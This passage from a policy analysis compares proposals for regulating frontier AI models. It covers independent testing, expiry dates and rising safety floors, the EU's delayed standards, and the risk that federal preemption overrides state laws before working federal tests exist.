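Khan recommends that the public body publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over the text. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly distinguishes between contributing to a standard and writing it. It would let the regulator require more than current industry practice. When one developer showed that a stronger safeguard worked, the regulator could require it of all developers in the next standard. Developers might then keep such discoveries secret, so the regulator would also need its own access to their research.

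A private tester that depends on one developer's fees may hesitate to fail that developer's model. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that developers pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the testers. It also proposes limiting how much of a tester's revenue can come from one developer, rotating testing teams and restricting staff moves between testers and developers.

Public testing avoids the conflict over fees, and Khan thinks it may be faster to set up while there are only about five frontier developers. Some risk of capture remains, because the government has to hire people who have worked at those companies. Few others have the experience, and some of these hires will expect to go back. She recommends cooling-off periods and rules that stop officials from handling cases that involve a former employer. Strict rules would make recruitment harder, but that is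 much easier to accept than developers quietly designing their own test.

### Making sure that replacement happens

A legislature can write a placeholder requirement so that someone has to revisit it. The mechanisms for doing this put pressure on different people and fail in different ways.

| Device | What it does | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Forces the legislature to vote if it wants to keep the rule | The rule lapses and nothing takes its place | The nine-year limit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation |
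| Fixed review | Forces an official to reconsider the rule by a set date | The official recommends nothing, or the legislature ignores the advice | California's yearly review of who its law covers |
| Floor that can only rise | Stops a revision from protecting the public less than before | A limit that was too strict by mistake becomes permanent | The minimum safety standards in the same proposal |
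| Delegated power | Lets a regulator change the rule without a new law | The regulator never uses the power | The European Commission's power over the EU compute threshold |
| Start when standards are ready | Spares companies from having to guess what the law requires | Slow drafting delays the duty | The first version of the EU's Digital Omnibus |

An expiry date works badly on its own. A short one lets opponents end the rule by blocking a renewal vote, while a long one leaves the details outdated well before the deadline. At the rate of efficiency gains the Reason Foundation reports, a doubling every 16 months, a fixed amount of computation would achieve about 108 times as much after nine years. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations in the final year would then match one that takes about 10²⁸ operations today.

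Under the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the regulator would review the compute threshold and the safety standards on a fixed cycle, and would eventually replace the threshold with a definition based on what models can do. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would examine each part of the system before that part expired, so that Congress would have evidence when it voted on renewal.

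Delegated powers are useful when technical details change quickly, but they need a procedure. Khan notes that American agencies must publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons before they change binding requirements. This slows each revision, but it gives companies time to prepare and lets outsiders object if the regulator gives in to industry. A sensible law would require the full procedure only for changes to the pass mark and let officials make small corrections to the test more quickly, such as replacing a leaked question.

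#### Waiting for the standards

The EU considered making some duties start only when standards were available. Under the original AI Act, the rules for high-risk systems would have applied from August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The standards were late, so in November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would change these dates.

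Under that proposal, the duties would have started after the Commission decided that standards and other guidance were ready, six months later for uses such as hiring and 12 months later for regulated products. If the standards never arrived, the duties would have started anyway, on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to drop the link to standards and keep those two dates as fixed start dates for the duties. This gave companies 16 more months in the first case and 12 in the second, but the standards may not be finished by then.

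The first version had a serious weakness because it would have rewarded companies for slowing down the European standards they help to write. Each month of delay would have saved them a month of compliance costs. The proposal limited this gain by setting latest possible dates for the duties to apply. Without those dates, a company that disliked a duty could have postponed it indefinitely by arguing over technical details.

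If duties take effect on fixed dates, a delay in the standards harms companies too, because they have to comply with open-ended duties until the standards are finished, so both sides have a reason to finish them. But fixed dates also mean the EU may put another placeholder into force in December 2027 if the standards aren't ready.

Waiting for technical standards would be much riskier for frontier models than for hiring software. When a hiring standard is late, some applicants are exposed to unfair decisions, but courts can partly remedy that harm. If regulators waited for a standard on biological uplift, a dangerous model could be subject to no rule in the meantime. The EU already applies its duties to frontier models and uses the code of practice as a stopgap, which seems the better choice for severe risks.

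#### A floor that can only rise

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that federal safety standards never fall below a level already in force. This rule is meant to stop developers from weakening their promises when a competitor moves ahead, as they can under their own frameworks. But the first version of any test for biological uplift will have mistakes, and a rule that only allows tightening might preserve them.

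The blueprint allows technical requirements to become less strict as the science improves, provided that the public never gets a lower margin of safety than it had in the previous cycle. If the rule instead protected a specific procedure, such as an eight-week trial with at least 260 participants, a regulator could not adopt a test that was better but smaller.

Even this version treats mistakes unequally. Suppose the limit is a 1.8-fold uplift and the first test has a bias.

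If the limit is an uplift of 1.8 and the test gives 1.8 when the true uplift is 3, the test lets through models that are more dangerous than the government intended. An accurate test with the same limit would be stricter, so the regulator could adopt it at once.

If the limit is 1.8 and the test reports 1.8 when the true uplift is only 1.3, the test blocks models that the government meant to allow. Switching to an accurate test with the same limit would let through models with a higher true uplift than before. Someone could argue in court that this lowers the safety margin, and the regulator might have to set the new test's limit at 1.3, even though no politician chose that limit.

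A rising floor could therefore entrench a limit that is too strict, although regulators could still tighten a test that is too lenient. Entrenching a strict limit may be acceptable for help with biological weapons, but for cyber risks an unnecessarily strict limit would also hamper defenders. The rule might also lead regulators to set the first standard low, because they know they can never lower it later.

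A narrow exception would remove most of the difficulty by letting the regulator correct the limit to match the risk the government originally accepted. The regulator would first test the same models with the old and new methods, publish the comparison, and have independent experts confirm the size of the error. The scientific estimate (*b* in the example) could move in either direction, but the political decision (*a*) could only become stricter.

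The blueprint would also let senior officials respond to dangers that no standard covers by ordering a developer to stop developing, using or releasing a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This procedure is much clearer than the export controls that took Fable 5 off the market. But the blueprint leaves others to decide the length of the review cycle and the content of the first standards, so Congress could enact all of it without setting a pass mark for biological uplift.

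### Overriding state laws before federal tests exist

Several proposed federal laws would preempt, or override, state laws. A national rule has advantages because developers release the same model in every state and a catastrophe would not stop at a state border. But preemption can take effect the day the president signs the law, while the tests meant to replace the state rules may take years to develop.

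Khan identifies premature preemption of state laws as the main hazard in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint. The company wants Congress to adopt the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws, add a mandatory federal evaluation before release, and preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". The evaluation depends on several things that do not exist yet, including agreed ways to measure loss of control and a supply of qualified assessors. If Congress preempted state laws first, California's SB 53 would stop applying before its federal replacement could work.

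OpenAI's text allows a more favourable reading. It calls for preemption "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", and it would make evaluations mandatory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. If "in place" means that the federal tests are working, preemption would leave no gap, but there could be a long one if it means only that Congress has passed the law. Congress would have to settle this in the statute and define "the same frontier safety risks", a phrase Khan expects to cause years of litigation if it is left vague.

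The state laws do not set a minimum level of safety, but their duties on frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers produce the evidence that federal officials would need to write good standards. A federal law that ended these duties before its own tests were ready would make those tests harder to develop. Khan's argument is weaker if Congress copies the duties into federal law with immediate effect. It could do this for reporting and whistleblowing because the states have already drafted the text.

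#### A mandatory test that can run out of time

Under OpenAI's version, developers would still decide whether to release a model, even after the federal tests were ready. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. If CAISI missed the legal deadline for finishing an evaluation, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and CAISI has two teams that each take a month to evaluate a model. The teams could evaluate only 24 of the 30 models, so a fifth would go out without a completed evaluation. The share would be higher if several companies released models in the same month. Khan suggests extending the deadline for a limited time when CAISI falls behind, or giving it enough money to keep up. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, implies funding of about $100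 million a year. Khan thinks that with this funding, CAISI would be shorter of experts and classified computing facilities than of computing power.

OpenAI is reasonably concerned that a slow agency could hold up a product. An extension with a firm end date would address most of that concern. Granting permission automatically when the deadline passes is a poor rule for catastrophic risks, because evaluators are most likely to run late on a model that puzzles them.

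#### Other federal proposals

As Khan describes it, Anthropic's June proposal follows the pattern of the Federal Aviation Administration and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. This would give the federal rules much more force than OpenAI's version, but it also makes it more important to define what counts as failing a test, such as a biological one, before the government gets that power. Otherwise, officials will decide each case by judgment, much as they did with Fable 5.

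The Obernolte-Trahan draft includes a duty to report incidents, which could start before anyone agrees on how to measure uplift but would still need a definition of an incident. Congress passed a similar law for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in 2022, and Khan points out that four years later, the incidents companies must report still had no settled definition. If Congress had overridden state reporting laws in 2022, regulators could have gone all four years without those reports.

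Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act puts the steps in a better order. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, require developers to take part, and have the department use what it learned to recommend permanent rules to Congress. Officials would have evidence before they had to choose a pass mark, although developers would have to cooperate with tests that nobody had yet validated.

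Americans for Responsible Innovation offers the most direct solution to the ordering problem. Under its blueprint, complying with a federal rule would also satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. An equivalent federal duty could replace California's duty to publish a framework as soon as it took effect. Illinois's audit requirement would remain until the federal government began examining developers itself. States could also require more than the federal minimum.

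This would leave companies with two sets of rules for some time, and courts would have to decide which state and federal duties were equivalent. Congress could reduce these disputes by having a named official certify each equivalence. For biological uplift, the official could do so only after the federal test had passed its repeatability trials and the government had set a limit. State duties on biological uplift would continue until then.

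Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors who reintroduce them could have preemption start when a working federal test exists, instead of on the date of signature.
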